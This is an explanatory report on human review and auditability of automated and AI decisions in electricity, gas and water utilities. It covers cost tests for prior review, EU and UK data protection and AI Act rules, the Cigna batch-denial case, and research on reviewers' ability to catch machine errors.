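# Human review and auditability of AI decisions in utilities and other essential services

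## How AI enters utility decisions, and what review and audit mean

A utility is a company that supplies an essential service, such as electricity, gas or water, usually through a network of wires or pipes. Laying a second set of pipes down the same street rarely pays, so the company that owns the network often has a local monopoly. Governments respond with a regulator, a public body that sets or supervises prices and enforces duties of service. Great Britain's energy regulator is Ofgem. Its guidance for energy companies, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026), describes Ofgem's main objective as protecting current and future consumers, which includes keeping the supply secure. In the United States, most such regulators are state bodies, and they can order companies to cut their rates. *After gas companies' appeal, PURA again orders rate cuts* (Moritz, 2026) reports that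 Connecticut's regulator did so again in September 2026, after two gas companies had appealed.

If a water company wrongly cuts off a household, the household cannot switch to another supplier the way a dissatisfied customer can switch shops. The company's own staff, the regulator and the courts therefore have to do much of the checking that competition provides elsewhere, even when software made the decision.

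### Where utilities use AI

Most AI now used in utilities predicts or advises. L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out*, an undated industry survey, found that 62% of utilities used AI to forecast energy demand, 53% to monitor equipment and predict when it will need maintenance, and 48% in customer service. In Deloitte's survey, also undated, AI was most widely deployed in inspections, equipment monitoring and outage management. IBM's *Utilities in the AI era* found that more than two in five utilities used AI to organise their field crews. All three firms sell advice or technology to the companies they survey, and a utility that reports using AI may have only one tool in one department, so the figures are better evidence of where AI is used than of how much depends on it.

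Lucy Yu, whom the UK government appointed to promote AI in clean energy, called the use of AI across the British energy system "partial rather than systemic" in her *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (2026). She drew on around 80 survey responses and more than 40 interviews. She wrote in June 2026 that grid operations that run automatically within set limits were neither mature nor common anywhere in the world. Even so, there is pressure to automate. The number of instructions that the national control room issued to balance the electricity system grew tenfold between December 2023 and June 2025, to over 200,000, according to the UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026).

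Regulators are still finding out which AI systems utilities use. In September 2026, New York began requiring utilities to report their AI use twice a year (The News International, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*, 2026). In October, Connecticut's attorney general asked for a similar inquiry (Roman, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*, 2026).

### Four kinds of decision

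An automated decision is one that software produces, by fixed rules or by AI, and that takes effect on a person, a price or a physical system. An order to start a power station is a decision, but a forecast of tomorrow's demand is not yet one. Automated decisions in a utility fall into four kinds. The examples in the table are illustrations, not recorded cases.

| Kind of decision | Example | Who is affected | How fast | Can the company undo it? |
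|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | A model sorts drone photographs of power poles and passes a cracked pole as sound | Line crews and anyone near the pole | Seconds per photograph; the harm may come months later | Yes, until the pole falls |
| Pricing | Software moves a household to another tariff because of its meter readings | The household, and every other customer with a similar profile | Overnight; the customer sees it on the next bill | Mostly, with a refund, if somebody notices |
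| Employment | A scheduling tool gives a line worker three nights of storm call-outs | The worker and the rest of the crew | Minutes, often every day | Before the shift, yes; afterwards only with pay or rest |
| Continuity of supply | A smart meter cuts off a home that the billing system lists as in arrears | Everyone who lives there | Seconds, once the command goes out | It can restore supply, but not the night without heating |

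A disconnection stops a customer's supply, either on site or remotely through a smart meter. Speed varies among decisions of the same kind as well as between kinds. Passing the pole and tripping a circuit breaker are both safety decisions, but the breaker may have to act in a fraction of a second. Some decisions belong to several kinds at once. The UK government gives the example of choosing when to charge a fleet of electric vehicles, which affects the balance of the whole system, the load on local wires and the wholesale price of electricity.

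### The path of one decision

Suppose an electricity company has 10,000 customers who are behind on their bills and uses a model to help decide which ones to disconnect. One customer's case might go as follows.

1. The company's systems gather data: payment history, meter readings, and any note that somebody in the home is ill or elderly.
2. The model turns the data into an output, in this case a score of 0.86, which stands for the probability that the customer will not pay within 60 days.
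3. A threshold turns the score into a proposal. Managers have set it at 0.80, and 600 of the 10,000 accounts lie above it.
4. A member of staff may look at the account, then approve the proposal or override it. An override is a reviewer's change or rejection of the AI's output.
5. The company acts: its system sends a command and the smart meter switches the supply off.
6. The system writes a record of the data, the score, the threshold, the version of the model, the approver and the time.
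7. The customer can appeal, to the company and then perhaps to an outside body. In Great Britain that body is the Energy Ombudsman, which supports the settling of disputes between customers and energy companies, as Ofgem and the Energy Ombudsman's *Understanding AI in the energy sector* explains.

The choice of threshold affects how many customers are cut off by mistake, even when the model is well calibrated. Suppose that of every 100 customers with a score of 0.86, about 86 fail to pay, and that the model is equally accurate at other scores. If the 600 accounts above the threshold have an average score of 0.88, then about 72 of those customers (12% of 600) would have paid. The company would cut them off even though the model was working as designed. Managers or the regulator have to decide how many such mistakes are tolerable, because the model can't determine that.

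Data errors arise even earlier. If nobody recorded that the customer depends on a medical device at home, neither the model nor a reviewer who relies on the same data will have that fact. The risk is greater for some groups. Ofgem warns that people who rarely use digital services may be poorly represented in the data companies use to train AI.

A reviewer at step 4 also sees only the 600 accounts above the threshold. This does little harm here because the other customers keep their supply. It matters more when a model searches photographs for cracked poles, or account records for customers who need extra protection. The dangerous mistakes are then the cases the model fails to flag, and staff who check only flagged cases will catch none of them. Any figure for the catch rate, the share of wrong AI outputs that reviewers correct, should therefore include in its total the wrong outputs that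 never reached a reviewer.

### Rules, predictions, text and agents

What a reviewer should look for depends on the software. A fixed rule, such as "send no disconnection command while a complaint is open", always gives the same result for the same input. Ofgem considers established software testing methods suitable for systems like this. Reviewers can check the rule before it goes live, then concentrate on the data and the exceptions. A faulty rule repeats its error in every case it applies to, which makes the error damaging but fairly easy to find.

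Predictive models extract patterns from past data and apply them to new cases. A single case seldom shows whether a model is accurate. If a model gives a customer a 0.86 probability of not paying on time and the customer does pay on time, that does not prove the model wrong, because 14 in 100 customers with that score should pay on time. Review therefore requires one person to check the individual case for facts the model lacked and another to compare predictions with outcomes over thousands of cases. The comparison has to continue for as long as the model is in use, because a model becomes less accurate as conditions change, which engineers call model drift.

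Language models generate text. One use Ofgem describes is summarising a customer's earlier contacts, so that a call-centre worker doesn't have to read the whole file. Language models typically fail by stating something false in fluent prose, and Ofgem cautions that without extra checks such a failure can look just like normal operation. The worker can detect the error only by opening the file, which takes up the time the summary was supposed to save, so in practice a company has to choose which summaries to check.

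Agents are AI systems that carry out several steps towards a goal with little or no human oversight. An agent in customer service might read a complaint, look up the account, issue a refund and write to the customer. An agent in a network might send instructions to physical equipment. By the time a person approves the last step, the agent has already taken the earlier ones, so much of the review has to happen beforehand, when people decide which systems the agent can reach, how much money it can pay out and when it must stop and ask. The UK government reaches a similar view in a scenario of an energy system that largely runs itself, offered as a stress test rather than a prediction. In that scenario, people control the system mostly through its design, which includes what the builders automate, who has the authority to decide, and how people can observe, audit and reverse what the agents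 do.

The line between AI and other software is unclear in practice. Ofgem draws it by saying that nobody can fully test or completely explain an AI system, but anyone with a calculator can work through a predictive model with six inputs, while a conventional billing system with thousands of interacting rules may surprise the people who wrote it. The UK government uses a different definition in a call for evidence on energy datasets. It counts as AI any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, and it also welcomes examples of purely symbolic methods, which work with explicit logic. Knowing how a system can fail is therefore more important to a reviewer than knowing whether it is called AI.

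### Where the person stands

Human review is the examination of an AI output by a person who has the information, time and authority to change it. Take away any of these and what remains is a signature. If one clerk approves all 600 disconnections in an hour, each gets six seconds. That matters in law as well, because several data protection laws attach special rights to a solely automated decision, one in which no person has a meaningful part, and six seconds of attention may not amount to one. (Ofgem's glossary uses "automated decision-making" only for decisions without any human involvement, a narrower sense than the usual one.)

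With a human in the loop, a decision takes effect only after a person approves it. The delay hardly matters for a disconnection, but it rules out this arrangement for a battery that must respond at once to a change in the grid. Human approval suits slow and expensive choices. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab High level findings for licensees and stakeholders* (2026), which followed discussions with the industry about investment decisions, favoured a "human-led, AI-assisted" process over autonomous decision-makers. A person may still approve a decision without scrutinising it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information shows that it is wrong.

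With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The system can still act quickly, but the person has to notice and understand a problem in time to prevent damage. The UK government describes a way this could fail, in which a control room operator remains formally responsible for network security while an AI system processes thousands of variables a second, far more than the operator can meaningfully scrutinise.

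Review on appeal happens after the decision has taken effect, and the person affected has to start it. It costs the company little, since staff look only at disputed cases, but it works only when people know something has gone wrong. A family without electricity knows at once, but a family may never find out that a model used patterns in its meter readings to put it on a slightly worse tariff. Ofgem raises the risk that suppliers could use such inferences to influence prices or access to services without customers being aware. A low number of appeals is therefore weak evidence that a pricing system works well.

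A company can combine these arrangements, for instance by requiring approval before a disconnection and hearing appeals afterwards.

### Why review and auditability are separate

A decision is auditable if someone who was not involved can later establish what was decided, by what system, on what data and with whose approval. Auditability depends on an audit trail, the time-ordered record from which an investigator can reconstruct the decision. A company can have human review without auditability, or auditability without review, though people often use "oversight" to cover both.

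A supervisor might study a proposed disconnection for ten minutes, call the customer, learn that there is a newborn in the house and tell a colleague to stop the order. This is good review, but if nobody writes it down, an auditor a year later will find only an account in arrears that kept its supply, and won't be able to tell whether the reason was careful judgement, favouritism or a software fault. Conversely, a system may store every input, score and command for years, while no employee looks at any of it until a customer sues. Those records are excellent for an audit, but they didn't help the people whom the company wrongly cut off in the meantime.

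In its guidance, Ofgem treats audit and review as separate tasks. It asks companies to keep records that explain the basis of AI decisions, in detail proportionate to the risk, and to give users a way to escalate decisions that look wrong. A company can do one without the other, and often the engineers who build the system are responsible for the records while the managers who run the call centre or control room are responsible for escalation.

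A company cannot calculate what share of the model's errors its reviewers catch unless it logs what the model proposed, what the reviewer did and how the case turned out. Even in a complete log, a timestamped approval doesn't show whether the reviewer read the file or only pressed the button. The time between opening the case and approving it is better evidence, if the company records it.

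## Which decisions need a person before they take effect

No utility has enough staff to review every automated decision before it takes effect, so managers have to choose which ones a person must approve first. Frontier Economics' *Response to Ofgem's call for input on AI assurance* (2026), a submission by an economics consultancy, points out that a general duty of human oversight doesn't specify which cases need review, what the reviewer should see or how much delay is reasonable.

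### What makes prior review worthwhile

Ofgem describes risk as the probability of an adverse event combined with the severity of its consequences, and expects companies to match their controls to both. Severity is a sensible place to start, because a wrong disconnection in January can make somebody ill, while a reminder letter sent to the wrong customer requires only an apology. Frontier Economics argues that the harder an action is to reverse, the stronger the case for limiting what the software may do alone.

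Even an error that a company could reverse stays in place until somebody notices it, so it matters whether the person affected would notice and could object. Review on appeal doesn't correct pricing errors that customers never see, and even people who have lost their supply may struggle to complain if they are ill or can't charge a phone.

The number of people affected can be a reason for or against reviewing a single decision. If software proposes to lower the water pressure across a whole district, a ten-minute review by one engineer protects thousands of homes. If the same software makes thousands of small, separate decisions, it is usually better for a person to examine the software than to check each output. Frontier Economics adds that a fault affecting a few customers of one company may look trivial but could affect many more people if several companies buy from the same supplier.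 A regulator might see that pattern, which no single company would.

Uncertainty includes both a model's low confidence in a particular case and the company's limited knowledge of how well the model performs. Ofgem warns that the overall uncertainty of an AI component may be impossible to determine. That is a reason to have a person approve everything a new model recommends at first, and to let the model act alone only as evidence of its performance builds up.

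The remaining criterion is how much time there is for review. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose a framework that assigns human approval to high- and medium-risk systems and monitoring to low-risk ones. They developed it with examples from medicine, finance and education, and they acknowledge that review can delay urgent decisions. Some of a utility's most dangerous decisions, such as tripping a circuit breaker, leave no time for approval, so people have to apply their judgement beforehand, by setting the limits within which the equipment acts.

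### The cost test

Most of these criteria fit into one sum. Reviewing a decision before it takes effect pays when

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·M

where

- p is the AI's error rate, the share of its decisions that are wrong;
- d is the catch rate, the share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct;
- L is the loss from a wrong decision that goes through;
- c is the cost of one review;
- f is the share of right decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn;
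- M is the loss from each of those.

The left side is the average loss that a review prevents, and the right side is the cost of the review, including the damage reviewers do when they overturn correct decisions.

In an invented example, a model proposes disconnections and is wrong 2% of the time. Reviewers catch 60% of its errors, and each wrong disconnection causes a loss of £2,000. A review takes ten minutes of an employee's time at £48 an hour, or £8. Reviewers also wrongly overturn 1% of right decisions, at a loss of £100 each. Review therefore prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.60 × £2,000 = £24.00 per decision and costs £8 + 0.98 × 0.01 × £100 = £8.98, a net saving of about £15. Over 10,000 decisions, reviewers would correct 120 of the 200 wrong ones, let the other 80 through, and overturn 98 right ones, for a net gain of £150,200.

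If reviewers catch only 10% of the errors, the left side falls to £4.00 and the company loses almost £5 on every review. The break-even catch rate is about 22%, so a company that has never measured its catch rate doesn't know whether its reviews are worth what they cost. It also can't assume that the catch rate will stay the same if it spends less on each review, since a six-second glance costs pennies but catches few errors.

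The answer also depends on whose losses go into L. Suppose the company would pay £300 in compensation for a wrong disconnection and the household would bear the rest. Counting only its own money, the company gets £3.60 on the left side and concludes that review isn't worth the money. Frontier Economics argues that the calculation has to include harm to consumers that doesn't appear in a company's profit and loss account. I don't expect companies to include this harm unprompted, which is one of the better arguments for having a regulator set the requirement.

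A working appeals process makes prior review less valuable because it reduces L. Suppose an error costs £200 if the customer gets it corrected quickly and £2,000 if not, and three quarters of customers do get it corrected quickly. The average loss is then £650, the left side is £7.80, and prior review narrowly fails the test. But the quarter who don't appeal successfully may be mostly people who are ill or speak little English, and their loss is still £2,000. The company should do the calculation separately for such groups, because the overall average understates their losses.

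### Why harm to life needs a rule

A cost-benefit calculation should not determine whether a person reviews a decision when a mistake could kill someone. If reviews were expensive enough, the calculation would favor accepting a predictable number of deaths to save staff time. The people who died would not be the ones who benefited from the saving, and no later payment could compensate them.

The arithmetic is also unreliable here, because fatal errors are too rare for anyone to estimate their rate well. If a model makes no fatal error in 1,000 independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. If we set L at £2 million for illustration and keep the catch rate at 60%, the left side could be anything from zero to £3,600 per decision, so the answer depends on a guess at the error rate.

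Governments put a money value on small reductions in the risk of death when they decide, for instance, which roads to improve. This is defensible when dividing a budget among risks to people nobody can identify in advance, but it is a poor way to decide whether to phone a particular household that has told its supplier about a ventilator.

A utility could have a rule that it will not send a disconnection command to a home with a registered medical device until a named employee has confirmed that nobody there depends on the supply. Frontier Economics similarly treats legal safety duties as limits on what a company may choose, not as costs to weigh against benefits. The rule protects only the homes the utility knows about, so the utility also has to keep looking for homes missing from its register. Where there is no time for approval, the rule has to specify in advance what the equipment does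 by itself.

### Letting the model decide the clear cases

A company can review only some decisions of a given kind. In routing by confidence, the model decides the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a person. Under the cost test, with the figures above, review is worth its cost when the probability of error is more than about 0.75%, so the model should act alone only when its confidence is at least 99.25%.

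Suppose the model's confidence is above that threshold for 7,000 of the 10,000 decisions. The table compares two invented situations, each with 200 errors. In one, the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. In the other, a billing fault has credited some customers' payments to the wrong accounts.

| | 7,000 confident cases | 3,000 doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions, if confidence is a good guide | 14 | 186 |
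| Net gain from reviewing them all | −£46,186 | £196,386 |
| Wrong decisions, with the billing fault | 120 | 80 |
| Net gain from reviewing them all | £81,120 | £69,080 |

In the first situation, routing works very well. The company reviews fewer than a third of the cases and gains £196,386, compared with £150,200 if it reviewed them all. In the second, 120 wrong decisions go through without review. The model's confidence is high because it depends on how closely a case resembles past cases. When a customer's payments go to the wrong account, the data show nothing paid for four months, which looks almost identical to the record of someone who hasn't paid.

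The company wouldn't discover this from the cases it reviews, so it needs to check a random sample of the high-confidence cases too. A sample of 350 would contain about six wrong decisions in the second situation and probably one or none in the first. Staff should check the sample more thoroughly than usual, because if they caught 60% of the errors, they would find only three or four of the six.

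Another weakness of routing is that a case the model finds doubtful may be just as doubtful to a person. In the earlier example of 600 accounts proposed for disconnection, about 72 of the customers would have paid, but their files may look exactly like the others. A reviewer who only rereads the file will do no better than the model, but one who phones the customer might. It makes sense to send people the cases where they can find out something the model lacks, and the model's confidence is only a rough guide to which cases those are.

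### EU data protection law and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts solely automated decisions about people. Article 22, as the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted it in 2023, gives people the right not to be subject to such a decision if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

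A company can therefore comply in two ways. It can have a person take a real part in the decision, so Article 22 doesn't apply, or it can rely on an exception and offer human review afterwards. The contract exception looks hard to use for a supplier that wants to disconnect customers automatically, because the supplier would have to show that automation was necessary for something its staff could do by hand.

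The leading case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held on her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its business partners made the lending decisions.

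The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU judges were concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency wouldn't have to explain its score, and the lender couldn't explain it because it generally didn't know how the agency had calculated it. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

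Utilities are in a similar position when they buy credit scores to decide who must pay a deposit or who can have a contract. If a low score nearly always leads to refusal, the score probably counts as the decision, even if an employee signs the letter. The court didn't specify how often a company must follow a score to "draw strongly" on it. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that reviewers are passive, because they should usually agree with a very accurate score. To show that its staff make the decisions, a company will need examples of cases in which they didn't follow the score, with their reasons.

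### The United Kingdom's changed rules

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. The UK's data protection regulator describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

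Under the new articles, a company may generally take significant decisions about people by solely automated means. It must tell them about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. If a decision relies even partly on special category data, such as health information, the company also needs either the person's explicit consent or both a contractual or legal ground and a substantial public interest. A company can't take any significant decision by solely automated means on the basis of "recognised legitimate interests", a list of pre-approved purposes for using personal data.

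Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". The Act leaves that phrase largely undefined, though ministers can add detail by regulation. The fullest official interpretation is in draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator at the time. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) expects the reviewer to understand the system and its limits, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the result. The review has to happen every time, before the company applies the decision. Designing the system doesn't count as meaningful involvement, and neither do spot checks, because the decisions that nobody checks remain solely automated.

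In the draft's example of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. Its example of a decision without meaningful involvement is an algorithm that sets a factory worker's pay for each shift from predicted productivity, with nobody reviewing the result. The ICO lists access to essential services, employment opportunities and exposure to dynamic pricing among the effects that can make a decision significant, so three of the four kinds of utility decision can come under these rules.

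The guidance isn't final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026), and the ICO's *Technology* page later gave winter 2026 as the date for the final version. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026), and in mid-November its report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still called the guidance on automated decisions "forthcoming". A company that builds its review process on the draft should expect details to change.

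### The AI Act's high-risk list

The EU's AI Act bases its rules on what a system is for, whether or not it processes personal data. Its strictest duties short of a ban apply to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses of stand-alone AI in areas such as critical infrastructure, employment and access to essential services. Annex I covers AI built into products already subject to EU safety law, such as machinery. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each output.

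Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, stresses that Annex III covers specified uses, not every AI system in a listed sector. In the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024, the heading on access to essential services covers public benefits and services, creditworthiness, life and health insurance, and emergency calls, so it doesn't include every electricity disconnection. A model that scores customers' ability to pay may come under creditworthiness, but a tool that only lists unpaid bills probably doesn't.

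For critical infrastructure, the 2024 text covers AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, has since narrowed the meaning of "safety component". The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that AI functions which only assist users or optimise performance will not automatically be high-risk, as long as their failure poses no risk to health or safety. Much demand forecasting and crew planning would presumably fall outside the high-risk category. A program that sorts photographs of power poles also assists its users, but people can get hurt if it misses a cracked pole, so calling it an assistant shouldn't be enough to exempt it.

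The Omnibus also postponed the duties. According to the National Law Review, it entered into force on 27 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products under Annex I. Until then, a European utility with a high-risk system must comply with the GDPR but not with the AI Act's oversight duties.

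### Where the law and the cost test disagree

Frontier Economics recommends that companies treat the law as fixed and look for the best arrangement within it. This is sound advice, but following it produces some odd results for a company.

British data protection law would allow a supplier to disconnect a customer automatically and hear the objection afterwards, as long as the decision used no health data or other special category data. Energy regulation imposes its own conditions on disconnection. The cost test favours review beforehand if each error causes a loss of £2,000 and reviewers catch 60% of errors. Here a company should do more than data protection law requires, because a right to challenge a disconnection is much less useful to somebody whose home is already cold.

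The rules on health data may even encourage companies to ignore customers' illnesses. A model that considers illness before proposing a disconnection relies partly on special category data, so it faces stricter limits than a model that doesn't. A company could comply by removing health records from the model and never checking them, but that would be dangerous. It would be safer to keep the records out of the score and have a person check them before any disconnection command goes out.

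Other harmful decisions may fall outside the data protection rules. For example, software that opens the wrong valve is not making a decision about an identifiable person. The ICO's draft also excludes systems that only apply a simple rule set by a human, such as a business's rule that it accepts only certain payment cards. It is unclear whether "disconnect anyone who owes more than £500" is simple enough to be excluded, though the household would lose its supply in either case.

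Small price changes produce the opposite disagreement. If a wrong tariff costs a household £60, the left side of the test is 72p, far below the cost of a review. But the change may be legally significant for a household with very little money. The ICO's draft advises companies to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can confidently separate the people seriously affected from the rest. The supplier would then need to give customers a route to a human, even though reviewing each change in advance would waste money. The supplier would also be wise to test the pricing software. Across a million households, a 2% error rate would cost customers £1.2 million, which would justify a great deal of testing.

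Routing by confidence also raises a legal problem. In the example above, if people really review the 3,000 doubtful cases, the rules on solely automated decisions no longer apply to those cases. The rules still apply to the other 7,000, except for the random 350 that someone checks. The sample is worth taking because it may be the only way to find the billing fault, but a company can't present it as human review of all 7,000.

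The ICO's draft sets conditions for the reviewer, such as training and authority, but no minimum share of errors to catch. A reviewer could meet every condition, catch one error in ten and leave the company almost £5 worse off per case. Frontier Economics warns that having human review doesn't show that it works, and recommends testing what the reviewers change. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, so some companies may be paying for reviews that satisfy neither the law nor the cost test.

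## How often human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

In the disconnection example, review saved money when reviewers caught 60% of the model's errors and lost money when they caught 10%. A real company's catch rate depends on its reviewers' skill, but also on what information they see, how much time they have and what happens to them when they disagree with the software.

### What happens during a review

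The design of a review screen largely determines which errors a hurried clerk can catch. For example, when a clerk opens an account that the model has proposed for disconnection, the first screen might show the score, the recommendation and the payment history, while the notes of past phone calls are in another program that takes half a minute to load. If a payment went to the wrong account, the payment history would show only a gap, but the call notes may contain two complaints about it. A clerk in a hurry will decide from the first screen and not see the complaints.

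It also matters whether a clerk reads the file before seeing the model's recommendation, because a clerk who has read the file already has an opinion to compare with the recommendation. A clerk who sees the recommendation first may read the file looking for reasons to agree.

Time is the easiest condition to calculate. Four reviewers who each work seven hours without a break have 4 × 7 × 60 = 1,680 minutes for 1,200 cases, or 1.4 minutes per case. If one case in ten needs a ten-minute phone call, the calls take 1,200 minutes and leave 480 minutes for the other 1,080 cases, or about 27 seconds each. The company would need 29 reviewers to give every case the ten minutes assumed in the cost test.

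Overriding the model can be slow even for a clerk who has the authority to do it. Suppose approval takes one click, while an override takes five minutes because it needs a written reason and a manager's signature. Each override then takes as long as reviewing more than three other cases. Overriding is also riskier for the clerk than approving. If the clerk stops a disconnection and the customer never pays, the loss is attributed to the clerk, but a clerk who approves a wrong disconnection can blame the model.

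*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. The overseer needs an adequate understanding of the system, the self-control to act on their own judgement, the power to intervene effectively, and intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. Training can help with the first, but the others depend heavily on how managers organise and reward the work.

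### Cigna's batch denials

Human review can be cursory. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported with The Capitol Forum that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time in total, whereas spending even 1.4 minutes on each would have taken 7,000 hours.

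Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), compared the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's illness and flagged pairs that weren't on an approved list. According to former employees, doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took about ten seconds. The doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

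Appeals were unlikely to make up for this, since only 5% of people were expected to appeal, according to an internal document. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, though he would probably have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it was justified.

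Cigna disputed the report in *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, describing PxDx as simple sorting technology that uses no algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning. It said the process covers about 50 low-cost procedures, applies only after treatment, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. It also said that doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code, and that most patients pay nothing extra. Becker's reported Cigna's position that a physician reviews unmatched claims individually, no more than 50 at a time, in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*.

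Matching codes against a list is ordinary automation, so Cigna has a point about the technology. But the speed of the review matters whatever the software is called. The 94% figure covers claims the software paid automatically, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught a wrong denial among the rest.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case proceed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Cigna had argued that its doctors made the decisions. Judge Dale Drozd rejected a reading of the health plans that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", as quoted in Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He added that, on the plaintiffs' account, doctors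 who spent 1.2 seconds on each request couldn't even oversee the algorithm.

At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish how long the reviews took or that they were unlawful. Drozd dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. He also removed three plaintiffs from the remaining claims because Cigna produced evidence that PxDx never processed their cases, and the three offered no evidence in reply.

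Cigna (2025) denied in its formal answer that PxDx is an "algorithm". By August 2026 the company had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In that filing, both sides proposed a deadline of 29 October for the two named plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class. The trial was then scheduled for 30 November 2027, and a similar class action was under way in Connecticut.

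The reported 1.2 seconds came from Cigna's own documents. If a utility approves disconnections from a list, its case-handling software probably holds the data its managers need to calculate a similar figure.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act places the main duty for the quality of human oversight on the provider, the company that supplies the system. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the company that uses the system) to carry out, or do both. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

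The provider must also enable the people overseeing the system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

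The Act mentions only one cognitive bias, automation bias, and awareness of it is a modest goal. A clerk with 27 seconds per case may know about the bias and still have no time to open the file. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A software provider can explain the danger in a manual, but it doesn't set the deployer's staffing levels or monthly targets.

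Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The rule has exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Article 14 doesn't require a specific number of reviewers for other systems, and it doesn't set a minimum share of mistakes that reviewers must catch for any system.

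Requirements like these are common. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites research by Ben Green showing that more than forty US government policies call for human oversight or involvement in algorithmic decisions. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that people often can't do what such policies expect. They approve outputs without examining them, defer too much to the machine, or depart from its advice in biased ways. Their skills fade as the software takes over the work. It is also odd to ask people to catch the errors of a system that an organisation adopted because it outperforms people. Green would shift the burden from individual overseers to institutions, which seems right to the extent that managers, not clerks, control the conditions of review.

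### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission tested whether experienced staff would correct a discriminatory AI. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany, standing in for job applicants and borrowers, add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they chose how much borrowed money to return. The researchers then trained software on the results to predict who would do well. A "generic" version included gender and nationality among its inputs and strongly favoured men, while a "fair" version left both out.

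In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw recommendations from the fair system and 477 saw recommendations from the generic one. Those with an AI could see how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. The researchers also told them whether relying on the system might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

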